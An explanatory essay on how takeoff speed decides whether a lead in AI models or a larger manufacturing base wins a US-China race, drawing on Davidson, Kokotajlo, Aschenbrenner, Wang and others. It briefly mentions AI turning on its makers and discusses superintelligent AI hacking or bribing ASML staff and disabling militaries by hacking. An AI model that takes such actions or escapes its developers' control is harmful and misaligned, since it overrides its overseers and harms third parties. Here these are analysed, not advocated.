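# Takeoff speed and the contest between software leads and factory scale in an AI race

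## What takeoff speed means and why it bears on the race

A country can be ahead in artificial intelligence because it has the most capable models, or because it has the factories, robots and machine builders to mass-produce a good design. If one country has better models and its rival has more factories, takeoff speed will strongly affect which is ahead once AI can do most of the work that people do now. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it, and how quickly the economy follows.

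The country with the better models has a model lead, which is the number of months before its rival's best AI can do what its own best AI can do today. The country with more factories has a larger industrial base, meaning the factories, machine tools, robots, energy supply, suppliers and skilled workers it can turn to new production. The starting ratio is how many times larger that base is than the other country's when automated growth begins. Comparing a lead in months with a ratio of sizes requires knowing how much growth happens in a month. A month's head start makes a large difference when growth is very fast and almost none when it is slow.

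### Two meanings of "slow takeoff"

AI Impacts, a research project on the long-run course of AI, describes takeoff as AI's passage from a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one, and lists two well-known scales for its speed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence*, calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses world output instead, and calls a takeoff slow if output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year.

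Christiano's "slow" takeoff is still extremely fast by ordinary standards. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19 per cent a year, while the world economy has recently grown by around 3 per cent. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, an Oxford institute that studies the effects of AI, has objected to the label for similar reasons. He measures takeoff by what AI can do. The 2023 essay *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports that he expected about three years to pass between AI that can do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman systems within another year. The essay compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but dangerously steep.

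These yardsticks also differ in what they measure. Davidson's tracks AI abilities while Christiano's tracks economic output, and the two can move separately. AI could become far better than any human researcher within a year while factories, power stations and mines carry on at their old pace, in which case output would change little for some time. The reverse can also happen, as *A slow takeoff might still look fast* argues. If the AI-driven part of the economy starts at 1 per cent of the total and doubles every year while everything else stands still, total output grows by 7 per cent over the first three years combined and by 56 per cent in the eighth year alone. Someone watching GDP would see growth surge suddenly, even though the AI part had been doubling every year all along.

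Two people who both predict a "slow takeoff" may expect quite different races. If AI research is slow, a rival some months behind has models nearly as good as the leader's, so its extra factories are a large advantage. If research is fast and only construction is slow, the leader may for a while have far better AI but little to build with. From here on, software speed means the rate at which AI improves, and industrial speed means the rate at which AI-run physical production grows.

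### How software could speed itself up

In a software intelligence explosion, AI progress accelerates because AI systems improve AI software, while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. Better algorithms let the same chips run more copies of a model, or a smarter model, and these systems then look for further improvements.

Suppose a company's chips can run 1,000 AI researchers, and a year of their work makes the software twice as efficient, so the same chips can run 2,000. The next doubling takes more work because the easiest ideas are gone.

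- If it takes twice as much work, 2,000 researchers finish it in a year, and progress carries on at a steady rate.
- If it takes one and a half times as much, they finish in nine months, the doubling after that takes under seven, and progress accelerates.
- If it takes three times as much, they need eighteen months, then twenty-seven, and the acceleration never comes.

*How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an introductory article from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, frames the same condition as the question of whether doubling the research effort on algorithms, with the same chips, would at least double the algorithms' quality.

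Most technologies fail this test. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, give the photocopier as an example. The Xerox 914 of 1959 saved researchers trips to the library, and since Xerox's own staff could also work a little faster, it must have helped them develop the next photocopier, but this loop died out almost instantly. For AI, they think there is a roughly even chance that the loop would sustain accelerating progress, at least until software runs into some limit. The 80,000 Hours article puts the chance of a loop starting slightly higher, but expresses uncertainty about how far it would run.

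According to 80,000 Hours, Davidson estimated in 2025 that AI would most likely make three years of progress, and possibly as many as ten, in a single year. Algorithmic progress has recently about tripled the number of AI models that a given set of chips can run each year. Three years of such progress in one year would turn 10 million digital workers into about 270 million, and they would also be smarter.

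A fast takeoff might therefore make a short model lead matter much more. A six-month lead normally amounts to six months of progress. If the leader is making three years of normal progress in one year, the same lead amounts to a year and a half of progress, and if it is making ten, the lead amounts to five years. Bostrom calls the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. A country that could reliably disarm every rival before any of them could respond would have one. Whether five years' worth of AI progress would give a country anything like that depends partly on what the country can build.

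### How industry could speed itself up

In an industrial explosion, physical production grows faster and faster once AI-run machines can build more machines with little human labour. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note, envisions robot factories that build more and better robot factories. The network of factories reproduces as a whole, with some machines making parts for others, so no single robot has to copy itself.

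Suppose 1,000 robots can build another 1,000 in a year, along with the plant and power supply the new ones need. If every new robot does the same work, there will be about a million robots after ten years. If each doubling takes five years instead, there will be 4,000.

Today's factories can't grow like this, because a company can reinvest its profits in machines but can't manufacture workers. 80,000 Hours explains this using the economic idea of constant returns to scale: doubling both workers and tools produces about twice the output, but doubling only the tools produces much less than twice the output. A robot that can fully replace a worker removes the constraint, which is enough for fast, steady exponential growth. The acceleration comes from better technology because, as Forethought points out, robots that are twice as easy to make also multiply twice as fast.

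Forethought expects all this to start later than the software explosion and to run more slowly at first. Physical work is more varied than AI research, there is much less recorded data on how people do it, and real objects bring frictions that code does not. Robots also take longer to copy. A company can run millions of copies of a powerful model soon after training it, but will need years to produce its first few million humanoid robots after perfecting the design. Forethought tentatively estimates that self-replicating robots would at first take around a year to double in number, while a software explosion could be over in months.

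The boundary between the two is blurry. Before robots are good enough, AI could direct human workers by watching a production line through cameras and telling each person what to do next. This needs only cognitive ability, so a lead in software could begin to raise physical output early, to the extent that workers and regulators accept it.

Many forecasters expect a fast software phase followed by a slower industrial one. An 80,000 Hours article divides opinion into two camps. The "faster" camp expects an intelligence explosion lasting 3 to 12 months, then an accelerating industrial explosion. The "slower" camp, which includes more economists, doubts that software can do much by itself and expects chip production and robots to drive a gradual acceleration over 5 to 20 years. Even in the faster camp's scenario, growth eventually depends on factories. Once everybody has "a hundred PhDs checking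 every tiny decision", as the article puts it, another AI chip earns less than it costs to make unless there are robots for the AI to run.

This forecast also makes the two-country question hardest to answer. If the software explosion stalls while the industrial one continues for years, the rival may end up with equally good AI and more factories to use it in. If the two overlap, the leader may have used its months of far better AI to design machines that multiply much faster than anything the rival can build, in which case a larger stock of ordinary factories won't make up the difference. Forethought warns that in a fast industrial explosion, a nation leading in AI and robotics could quickly gain a decisive economic and military advantage. That seems right, but it assumes that the same nation leads in both.

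### The United States and China

The United States currently leads in frontier AI models and the chips that run them, while China leads in manufacturing. China accounts for roughly 28 per cent of world manufacturing value added and the United States for about 17 per cent, according to World Bank figures reported in *China and Russia cement their grip on global manufacturing* (Aris, 2026). Value added excludes the cost of bought-in parts and materials. The gap is wider on a gross measure, at around 35 per cent for China and 12 per cent for the United States, according to a National Academies report summarised in *U.S. Should Substantially Boost Support for Manufacturing USA Program* (Galvin, 2026). Both measures include food and clothing as well as machine tools, so they are only rough guides to how quickly either country could build robots.

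### What people disagree about

People who accept all these definitions still reach opposite conclusions about who would win, mostly because they disagree about a few factual questions.

One question is whether software can accelerate without more chips. In the example above, 2,000 AI researchers did twice the work of 1,000. But AI researchers need chips to run the experiments that test their ideas, and the number of chips has not changed. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input (here, AI researchers) can replace another (chips for experiments). If it is high, more thinking can make up for fewer experiments, but if it is low, the extra researchers mostly wait for chips.

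How long a model lead lasts also matters, because the rival can rediscover the leader's methods, copy them from published work and products, or steal them. Today's lead won't help in a takeoff if it is gone before the takeoff begins, and the leader might also lose it during the takeoff.

A country's compute stock, the AI chips it already has installed and powered, limits how many AI workers it can run. With identical models, a country with ten times the chips has roughly ten times the AI workforce. Chips also complicate the contrast between software and industry because they are made in factories. A country with a lot of industry might eventually use it to produce a lot of compute, if it can master the machinery for making chips.

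How fast automated industry can grow is probably the most uncertain of these matters, since nobody has ever run an economy without human labour. It largely determines the last of them, how much a larger starting base is worth. Suppose the rival's industrial base is twice the leader's, the leader begins automated growth a year earlier, and both then grow at the same rate. If automated industry doubles every year, the leader's head start cancels the rival's larger base. If it doubles every six months, the leader is twice the rival's size when the rival begins. If it doubles every four years, the leader has grown by only 19 per cent by then and is still far behind. The crossover is the combination of model lead, doubling time and starting ratio at which the two advantages are equal, which in this example is a one-year lead, a one-year doubling time and a ratio of two.

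## The case that a fast software takeoff makes the model lead decisive

People who expect the model lead to decide the race see it mainly as a head start in invention at a time when invention is many times faster than usual. They argue that once AI takes over AI research, it sets off a software explosion on the chips the leading company already owns, and a rival six months behind on the calendar falls years or decades behind in technology. The leader then applies its AI to robots, factories and weapons, and starts its industrial buildout before the rival has AI good enough to start one. By the time the rival can put its larger industrial base to work, much of it is obsolete.

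### Aschenbrenner and the Gulf War

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes this case in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. His main analogy is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and had plenty of time to dig in, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and over 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years in areas such as guided munitions, tank sights and early stealth.

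He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at almost every mental task, to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. That is at least ten times the normal speed, so a lead of two or three years would equal at least 20 or 30 years of normal progress, the size of the technological gap between the two sides in the Gulf War. He also thinks robot factories could raise growth to tens of per cent a year, so that within a decade the leader would have far more weapons as well as better ones.

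Aschenbrenner goes further. He thinks that in a rapid intelligence explosion, a lead of "mere months" could be decisive. In that time, AI might go from roughly human-level to substantially superhuman, and it could then perhaps disable an older military by hacking before anyone had built much. If so, the size of the rival's industrial base would hardly matter. This is the most speculative part of his case, since nobody has shown that hacking alone can disable a major military.

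He did not think the American lead was safe. In the previous decade China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total, so it might build bigger data centres, and he thought it could easily steal the algorithms or the finished models. If China then took fewer precautions, it might reach superintelligence first.

### Kokotajlo's six-month lead

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and founded a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, has defended a stronger version. He is the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025. His coauthor Eli Lifland told Filan (2026), in *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that in the scenario AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence in about a year, during 2027, and the industrial explosion follows in 2028.

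Kokotajlo applied these speeds to national leads in a 2025 exchange with Tom Davidson, who had just written Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). It starts from the idea that automated economies may grow faster as they get bigger, in which case the leading economy's share of world output would keep rising. But the other countries could pool their resources through trade and outgrow any leader with less than half of world output. Davidson tentatively concluded that a leading country could overcome this, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop others copying its technology.

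Kokotajlo replied, in the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, that preventing copying would take very little effort, because people copy things at human speed. If a country were making progress at 100 times the normal rate, foreign engineers would need months or years to take apart its new product, work out how it was made and set up a production line, and by then the product would be out of date. Leaks would also become rare, since hardly any humans would know the important secrets.

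Davidson asked why AI wouldn't speed up copying as much as inventing. He was imagining good AI on both sides, while Kokotajlo was imagining a rival whose AI was months behind. In *AI 2027*, when the leader's algorithms are improving at 100 times normal speed, a project six months behind does not yet have AI as good as the top human researchers. Davidson agreed that this gap would be huge, about a million-fold in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. He thought this might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times faster.

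Kokotajlo argued that if things are generally going 100 times faster, a six-month lead is like a 50-year lead. He said that over the last century, a lead of about 20 years in military technology was arguably enough for a small nation to beat a large one, and suggested that anyone who doubted this use 40 years instead.

### Could Israel outgrow the world?

Kokotajlo argued in the 2025 exchange that China "or even maybe Israel", his example of a small nation, could outgrow the rest of the world, given the speeds in *AI 2027*, a six-month lead, and no war or trade embargo.

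In his first version of the example, he gave Israel 5 per cent of the world's compute and the United States more than ten times as much, but he conceded that with so many more chips the United States would catch up quickly. So he stipulated that the United States needs six more months to reach superintelligence.

This is a big concession, because a gap that would take an equal rival six months to close might take a rival with much more compute far less time. The thought experiment leaves this out by assuming a fixed gap. The exception currently helps the United States, which leads in chips as well as models, but it makes a lasting lead for a small country much less likely.

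In the revised example, Israel spends its six months selling software, drugs, films and consulting abroad, and uses the income to buy up rare minerals and other materials. It converts its factories to make cheap and effective robots, and is months away from covering its desert with fusion reactors and mines. When the United States gets superintelligence and starts converting its own factories to build its first robots, Israel already has very advanced factories mass-producing robots and weapons.

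Kokotajlo adds that Israel would eventually have to turn its economic advantage into control of territory, or the rest of the world would catch up. So even in the example most favourable to the model lead, the larger countries can recover if the leader leaves them alone for long enough.

In *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, a September 2025 conversation with Rodriguez, Kokotajlo described in more detail how a buildout might begin. The company with superintelligence would buy car factories or partner with them, since cars and robots use similar parts and materials. It would hire millions of people, many of them unskilled, for the AI to direct. It would make mining robots, construction robots, machine tools and ore-processing equipment as well as humanoid robots, because the aim is to build more factories. Kokotajlo thinks all this could go about five times faster than American industrial mobilisation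 in the Second World War. He expects AI to learn to control robots very quickly, and sees producing enough of them as more of a bottleneck.

### The premises that carry the weight

Someone could accept that AI will automate AI research and that better AI will design better machines without concluding that a six-month lead is decisive. That conclusion depends mostly on four further premises.

- The software explosion has to go a long way before it stalls. High speed isn't enough, because if the whole explosion yields ten years' worth of progress, the leader can't use it to get more than ten years ahead. Kokotajlo's scenario involves a million-fold gain in six months. Davidson's central estimate of three years' progress in one year would be a gain of only about 27-fold. Much of this turns on whether software can keep accelerating without more chips.
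- The software and industrial explosions have to overlap. Kokotajlo agrees that if the software explosion fizzles out and the industrial one then takes many years, trailing nations could catch up or almost catch up, which is Davidson's main reply. Kokotajlo expects the two to blur together.
- Automated industry has to double extremely quickly while the leader still has much better AI.
- The rival has to stay behind. In *AI 2027* it doesn't stay far behind, because China steals the leading company's model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and cuts the American lead to a few months. The race then ends in a deal between the two countries. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that a real theft was "quite plausible", and that security staff at AI companies assume China has already got in.

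A leader might also hold its rival back by sabotage, which Davidson called Kokotajlo's strongest argument in the 2025 exchange.

Kokotajlo expects that by the time the rival has closed a six-month gap, the leader will have more than half of the world's industry, weighted by how useful it is for further growth. If industry elsewhere did not grow, American industry would have to double about every two and a half months to go from 17 per cent of world manufacturing to more than half in six months. A country starting with 1 per cent would have to double its industry about every four weeks. At one doubling a year, which is roughly what Davidson expects at first, the United States would go from 17 per cent to about 22 per cent in those six months.

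Kokotajlo's weighting makes the target easier to reach. If ordinary factories are nearly useless in the new economy, the leader may start with a large share of what counts. But it is hard to judge in advance whether they would be useless, especially since the buildout he describes starts by converting car factories.

Davidson moved some way towards Kokotajlo's view during the exchange. He had calculated that a single company starting with $1 trillion of physical capital would need to double it nine times, about once a month, to outgrow the world, whereas he expected a doubling to take a year just after AI reached human level. He came to think that he should instead consider the doubling time at the end of the software explosion, when the company would have much better AI and more experience with robots. He then found the scenario more plausible, but would still bet against it.

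### Do months really become decades?

The leader would make 50 years of normal progress in six months only if progress ran at 100 times normal speed throughout. If the speed instead climbed from normal to 100 times normal at a constant percentage rate, the leader would make about 11 years' worth.

The multiplication also assumes that building, testing and shipping go 100 times faster along with research, because Kokotajlo's condition was that things are *generally* going at that speed.

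Suppose a new weapon or robot normally takes ten years to develop: five years of thinking, and five of building prototypes, testing them and setting up production. If AI does the thinking 100 times faster, that part takes under three weeks. The physical work still takes five years, so the project goes only twice as fast, and a six-month lead equals one year of development at the normal pace. The table shows what happens if the physical work gets shorter too.

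| Time left for physical work | Overall speed-up | What a six-month lead is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years (no change) | 2 times | 1 year |
| 1 year (5 times shorter) | 10 times | 5 years |
| 6 months (10 times shorter) | 18 times | 9 years |
| 10 weeks (25 times shorter) | 40 times | 20 years |
| Under 3 weeks (100 times shorter) | 100 times | 50 years |

The even split between thinking and physical work is an illustration, but with any substantial amount of physical work, the conversion depends much more on how much that work can be sped up than on whether AI thinks 100 or 1,000 times faster. To reach the 20 years that Kokotajlo considers arguably decisive, the physical work in this example has to go 25 times faster. A fivefold speedup, as in his comparison with wartime mobilisation, gives only five years.

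Kokotajlo replies that better designs need fewer experiments. In the 2025 exchange, he imagines superintelligent researchers working out the theory first, then running only the "minimum necessary experiments" to narrow down the most promising designs. They could run many of these at once, in perhaps thousands of laboratories that the leading company had bought around the world. He thinks there is between a 5 and 50 per cent chance that AI could develop nanobots, or something similarly powerful, this way in under three months. Davidson agrees that the chance is above 5 per cent.

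The reply seems strongest where scientists understand the physics well enough for calculation to replace most prototypes. It is weaker for unknowns such as how a part wears or why a production line keeps making faulty units. Running tests in parallel also doesn't help much when each test's design depends on the previous result. So the physical work could plausibly shrink a great deal, but a 100-fold reduction across a whole economy is a much stronger claim than a 100-fold speed-up in research.

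Kokotajlo accepts such a limit for social progress. Speaking to Rodriguez in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), he said that AIs thinking 100 times faster than people would not bring centuries of social progress in a year, because the humans involved would still think at normal speed. He expects the pace to fall in between, since people would have AI assistants. The same limit presumably applies to any technology that soldiers, workers or officials have to learn to use.

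Nuclear weapons might also prevent one country from dominating another, even with a lead of decades. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, pointed out to Davidson that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't impose its will on either. Davidson agreed he had overlooked this, but thought a country so far ahead would probably find a way to remove its rivals' ability to retaliate at some point. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner suggests that better sensors could find submarines, tiny drones could sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories could make thousands of interceptors for every missile. Making that many interceptors and drones would take a lot of manufacturing, so a country would again have to turn its lead in design into a lead in production first.

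### What has changed since

The forecasters have changed their dates more than their reasoning. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier model had, partly because the group now expected less of a speed-up from AI before that point. According to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for the milestone then moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August 2026, his median for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028.

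A later takeoff doesn't clearly favour either side. The rival gets more time to improve its models and expand its industry. But robots also get more time to improve, and Davidson thinks this would make very short industrial doubling times more plausible once the software explosion began.

Kokotajlo told Rodriguez in 2026 that the balance of power would swing wildly towards whichever nation got superintelligence first, and he counts this among the dangers. In a published plan for avoiding the race, he now proposes a verified deal in which the United States and China ban rapid intelligence explosions, publish their AI research and let other countries catch up. One reason is that he thinks AI is more likely than not to turn on its makers under current conditions, in which case the winning country would gain nothing from its lead.

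Anthropic argued in 2026 that the United States and its allies might "lock in a 12-24 month lead" by 2028 if they stopped China from evading chip export controls and from training its models on the outputs of American ones. A lead that long would need a much smaller speed-up in technology to be worth decades of normal progress. A six-month lead is worth 20 years only if technology as a whole advances 40 times faster than normal, but a 24-month lead would need only a tenfold speed-up.

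## The case that a slow, physically limited takeoff favours the larger manufacturer

The country with more factories might win even if the leader's AI pulls far ahead for a while, because the leader may not be able to build much in that time. On this view, the software explosion levels off and the rival gets comparable AI within months or a few years, before most of the physical buildout has happened. Both countries then have AI that can run factories, and the one with more machines, energy, suppliers and workers for the AI to direct will produce more.

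### How the argument works

Suppose the leader's software explosion lasts a year, then stalls because its AI researchers have found most of the improvements its chips allow. The rival reaches the same level a year later. If automating most physical production takes another fifteen years, the leader will have had better AI for only a small part of the buildout.

If automated industry doubles every five years, a two-year head start lets the leader grow by only 32 per cent before the rival begins, but American manufacturing would have to grow by about 65 per cent to match China's.

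Once the two countries have equally good AI, the smaller manufacturer has no obvious way to catch up. Today, a country with few machines per worker can often grow quickly because each extra machine adds a lot to its output. If machines can also do the workers' jobs, that advantage largely disappears. In a March 2026 interview on Forethought's podcast *ForeCast*, the Stanford economist Phil Trammell discussed why catch-up growth between rich and poor countries could end. If both countries grow at the same rate, one with twice the other's industry will still have twice as much ten years later, and it will have more than twice as much if automated economies grow faster as they get bigger.

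The larger manufacturer's advantage also depends on which kind of automation is under way. Forethought divides the industrial explosion into three stages: human workers following AI instructions, robots doing all the physical labour, and nanotechnology. In the first stage, AI relies on existing factories and their workers, so a country with more of both can produce more. Nanotechnology might need very little from today's factories. A slow takeoff would keep the world in the earlier stages for longer.

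Military planners often make a similar argument. Liza Tobin (2025), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, called manufacturing China's key strategic advantage and said China could outproduce the United States in a protracted war. Production capacity matters less in a short war because countries mostly fight with the weapons they already have. A fast takeoff might be like a short war in this respect.

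### Davidson's reply to Kokotajlo

Davidson made this argument in the 2025 exchange with Kokotajlo, using Germany as an example of a country without the best AI. He said that once the software explosion ended, Germany would have access to AI roughly as good as the leader's, and a long industrial phase might give it time to catch up. Kokotajlo doubts the industrial phase would last that long, and thought that even if it did, the trailing nations would end up substantially further behind the leader than they started. If the phase is long, the argument is stronger for China than for Germany, because China would start with more industry than the leader.

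Davidson also thought that the leader would depend on existing companies, which could slow it down during the months when it was ahead. His main example was ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. The leading AI company would progress fastest by combining its AI with ASML's knowledge. But ASML could demand a large share of the profits, or wait six months and deal with the runner-up instead.

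Kokotajlo replied that superintelligent AI would find a way round this. It could hack or buy ASML, bribe its employees, or pay its suppliers enough to work for the AI company instead. He thought the AI company could then build its own machines in less than six months.

Davidson doubted that hacking would work, because ASML already protects itself by keeping data on machines with no internet connection and knowledge in people's heads. Going to its suppliers instead would take many months, since ASML's own factories contain many years' worth of the suppliers' output. The entire lead in Kokotajlo's example is six months, so a delay this long would matter a great deal.

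The ASML example could favour either country. China could forbid its manufacturers to work with an American AI company, which would cut the leader off from a large share of the world's machine builders and parts suppliers. But Kokotajlo pointed out that robots, raw materials and ordinary manufacturing have many more alternative suppliers than chipmaking equipment does. Davidson thought ASML and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC were the hardest companies to replace, and both are in places much friendlier to the United States than to China.

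### Could an authoritarian state lose the AI race and win the industrial one?

In January 2026, Davidson and his Forethought colleague Will MacAskill discussed whether authoritarian countries could lose the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and still win the race to industrial dominance. AGI usually means AI that can do almost any mental work that people can. The conversation, Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, also covered why authoritarian regimes might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion.

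The most important advantage may be the power to make a country invest more. Robot factories can produce either more robot factories or things for people to consume. Suppose an authoritarian government makes its automated industry reinvest 40 per cent of output, while a democracy's industry reinvests 20 per cent. If the authoritarian country's industry doubles every year, the democracy's will double about every two years. If both industries start at the same size, the authoritarian country could begin a year late and still catch up a year after it started. Three years after that, it would have nearly three times as much industry as the democracy.

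An authoritarian government could also overrule local objections to mines, power lines and factories. This power becomes more valuable as construction gets faster. If robots can build a power station in two months, a two-year approval process takes up more than 90 per cent of the project's total time. The government could also order people to work wherever the AI needed them, which would help most before robots could do all the physical work.

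Democracies can do many of these things when they feel threatened. For example, the United States converted car factories to make weapons in the Second World War. In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Moorhouse and Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, discuss why competition makes it hard for countries to keep choosing slow growth. If Binder is right, a democracy that saw its rival pulling ahead would probably relax its rules, but perhaps too late.

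Forced investment can also go into the wrong things. In a market economy, prices help companies work out what to make and how. A listener commenting on the conversation between Davidson and MacAskill suggested that AI could take over only part of this role. It could probably calculate what resources a carpenter needs to make a chair, but would find it much harder to learn how much each person wants one. This would be a serious problem for a government trying to make its citizens better off, but might matter less for one that mainly wanted robots, power stations and weapons, because its planners would already know what to produce.

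Davidson and MacAskill also discussed why having twice a rival's GDP could amount to a 30-year technological advantage, enough for military dominance. If so, the country that won the industrial phase could end up with better technology too, even if it had started with worse AI. But an economy can double by building more of the same factories, without improving its technology. To gain a technological lead, the larger country would also have to use its extra output for research whose results its rival couldn't copy.

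Even if China pulled ahead on Earth, the United States might have an advantage in space. Davidson discussed this later in 2026 with Avi Parrack, a former Forethought researcher, in an episode published in Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter. SpaceX could give the United States around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, and the country might use that capacity to place missile interceptors in orbit or to keep rivals out of space. Rivals could respond by jamming or hacking satellites, or by attacking launch sites. So a single ratio of industrial bases can hide large differences in what each country can make.

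### The version without an intelligence explosion

Some people who favour manufacturing don't expect software to take off, or don't base their argument on it. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that talking about an intelligence explosion is like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Physical power did increase drastically, but the name is misleading because so much else changed too. The comparison suggests that a lead in intelligence alone might matter less than it sounds, though it doesn't show that China would win.

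Dan Wang (2025), who writes about Chinese technology and industry, also doubts in his *2025 letter* that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive strategic advantage. He thinks Chinese AI companies are behind American ones, but not by years, and are well placed to follow closely if an American company builds superintelligence first.

Wang suggests that if both countries had similar AI, the United States, whose economy depends more on services, might use it to write more presentations and lawsuits, while China could use it to make more electronics, drones and munitions. Chinese companies have been more interested in putting AI into robots and production lines than in building superintelligence. China's electricity generating capacity was a third of America's in 2000 and more than two and a half times as large in 2024.

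Wang concludes that unless the United States builds more power, revives its manufacturing and gets better at using AI, "China might do better when compute is no longer the main bottleneck". Chips currently limit how much AI anyone can use, which helps the United States. If chips became plentiful, electricity and factories would be more likely to set the limit. Selling a rival advanced chips would bring this about sooner, and Wang notes that the Trump administration has been generous in selling chips close to the best available.

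Wang argues that a lead might not last, pointing out that the United States couldn't keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb. Sam Roggeveen, who runs the Lowy Institute's international security programme, thinks being first to the bomb mattered a great deal during the Second World War. In *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, he says it is less clear how much countries lost by coming second, third or fourth in the Cold War. The United States had the bomb to itself for four years after 1945 and didn't use that time to stop the Soviet Union from building one.

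Gwern, in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, asks supporters of an AI race what good it would do to reach AGI a year or two early and then stand by while rivals catch up. The question is hard to answer for anyone who expects a modest lead to decide the race without war or sabotage, though less so if the leader can peacefully outgrow its rivals before they catch up, as Kokotajlo believes.

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, makes a narrower argument about hardware in Hyperdimensional's *The Bitter Lessons*. He thinks American robots may well be smarter and safer because American companies train better AI. But he expects Chinese robots to be stronger, more flexible and more durable because China makes better batteries, actuators (the parts that move a robot's joints) and other components. He says this is already true, and that China might soon overtake the United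 States in robot software as well.

Ball believes the United States will have to rebuild its manufacturing, and that this will take many years. He would put robotics near the top for investment from American trade deals and data centres near the bottom, because data centres already have plenty of money. If the takeoff were slow enough, the United States might have time to rebuild.

But Ball remains optimistic about the American strategy. American companies lead in models, chips and cloud computing, and he thinks they are much better at building complex software systems and selling them to the world. He also thinks people probably overrate China's ability to keep up on AI benchmarks. So he agrees that the larger manufacturer has better robot hardware, but doubts that its AI will be comparable.

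The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* drops the second part of the argument. It attributes China's advantage to its record of deploying new technology quickly and at scale, rather than to keeping pace with AI research. That record might be enough for an advantage in the next few years, but the argument about a takeoff also requires the rival's AI to become comparable to the leader's. Otherwise, the leader could keep designing better factories throughout the buildout.

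### Does the rival's AI have to be equally good?

The rival needs AI that can direct workers, control robots and keep production lines running, but it may not need the best AI. Ball points out that Chinese companies release capable models that anyone can download and run cheaply, so manufacturers can put them into many kinds of machines without training their own. If running a factory takes only a certain level of ability, the rival could reach that level while still well behind the leader.

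But the larger manufacturer can keep its advantage only if its AI is good enough to make its industry grow about as fast as the software leader's, and AI that can run today's factories may not be. Suppose the leader has half as much industry, but uses better AI to design factories that double every two and a half years, while the larger manufacturer's double every five. The leader would catch up in five years.

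The larger manufacturer also needs enough chips. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* argues that China may match individual American models, but that this would not be strategically decisive, because the United States has much more compute for spreading AI through its economy. A country could have AI good enough to run any of its factories without having enough copies to run all of them. Models that need less compute would help, since each chip could do more work, but they would help the United States too.

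### Can its factories make the right things?

A large industrial base is worth much less if it makes the wrong things and can't easily switch. China looks well placed to make robots, since it already produces good batteries and actuators and has many car factories to convert. Wang describes semiconductors and aviation as the two fields where China is still substantially behind the West. This is a significant weakness because China would need chips to run its robots, and aircraft matter in a war.

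Software might also make it easier for a smaller manufacturer to catch up. *Advanced Manufacturing*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, says that American companies are pioneering "software-defined manufacturing", which uses software to control and reconfigure production. If manufacturers across the United States adopted it, this could offset China's advantages. Such wide adoption is far from certain, since a new technique in a few companies is very different from a new industrial base. But China has also had trouble persuading its manufacturers to adopt advanced technology, so it can't count on converting its factories quickly either.

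Radically new machines would make today's factories less useful, but those factories would still have to make the motors, cut the metal and wire the power supplies for the first new machines. A larger manufacturer could probably build more of this first generation, even if its old factories contributed little after that.

### Would demand or politics hold it back?

China's economic system might stop it from using its factories well. Guo and Xu (2026), in *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*, blame the way the government runs the economy for a "vicious cycle" of weak demand, overcapacity and persistent deflation. They conclude that China can't lead an AI industrial revolution. Companies that already can't sell everything they make have little reason to buy robots to make more.

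This objection seems strongest against the gradual version of the case, in which private companies automate to increase their profits. In an industrial explosion, much of the demand for robots would come from factories making other robots. A government could also order the machines itself, as governments do with weapons in wartime. But it would have to pay for them or force companies to supply them at a loss, and the same power to direct investment could produce many useless robots.

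Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* is more positive about Chinese demand and describes a protected home market and vast production capacity as China's two structural advantages. Guo and Xu could still be right, since keeping out foreign competitors doesn't make Chinese consumers spend more. Rhodium also thinks that, beyond the models themselves, China needs access to global markets to create value from AI. The United States and its allies could therefore hold back the buildout by buying less from China.

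Rhodium concludes that the United States can match China's scale only as part of a coalition. A coalition that included Japan, South Korea and Germany would have a much larger industrial base than the United States alone, so China might no longer be the larger manufacturer. But the allies would have to agree to share AI, materials and orders when each had strong reasons to build up its own industry first.

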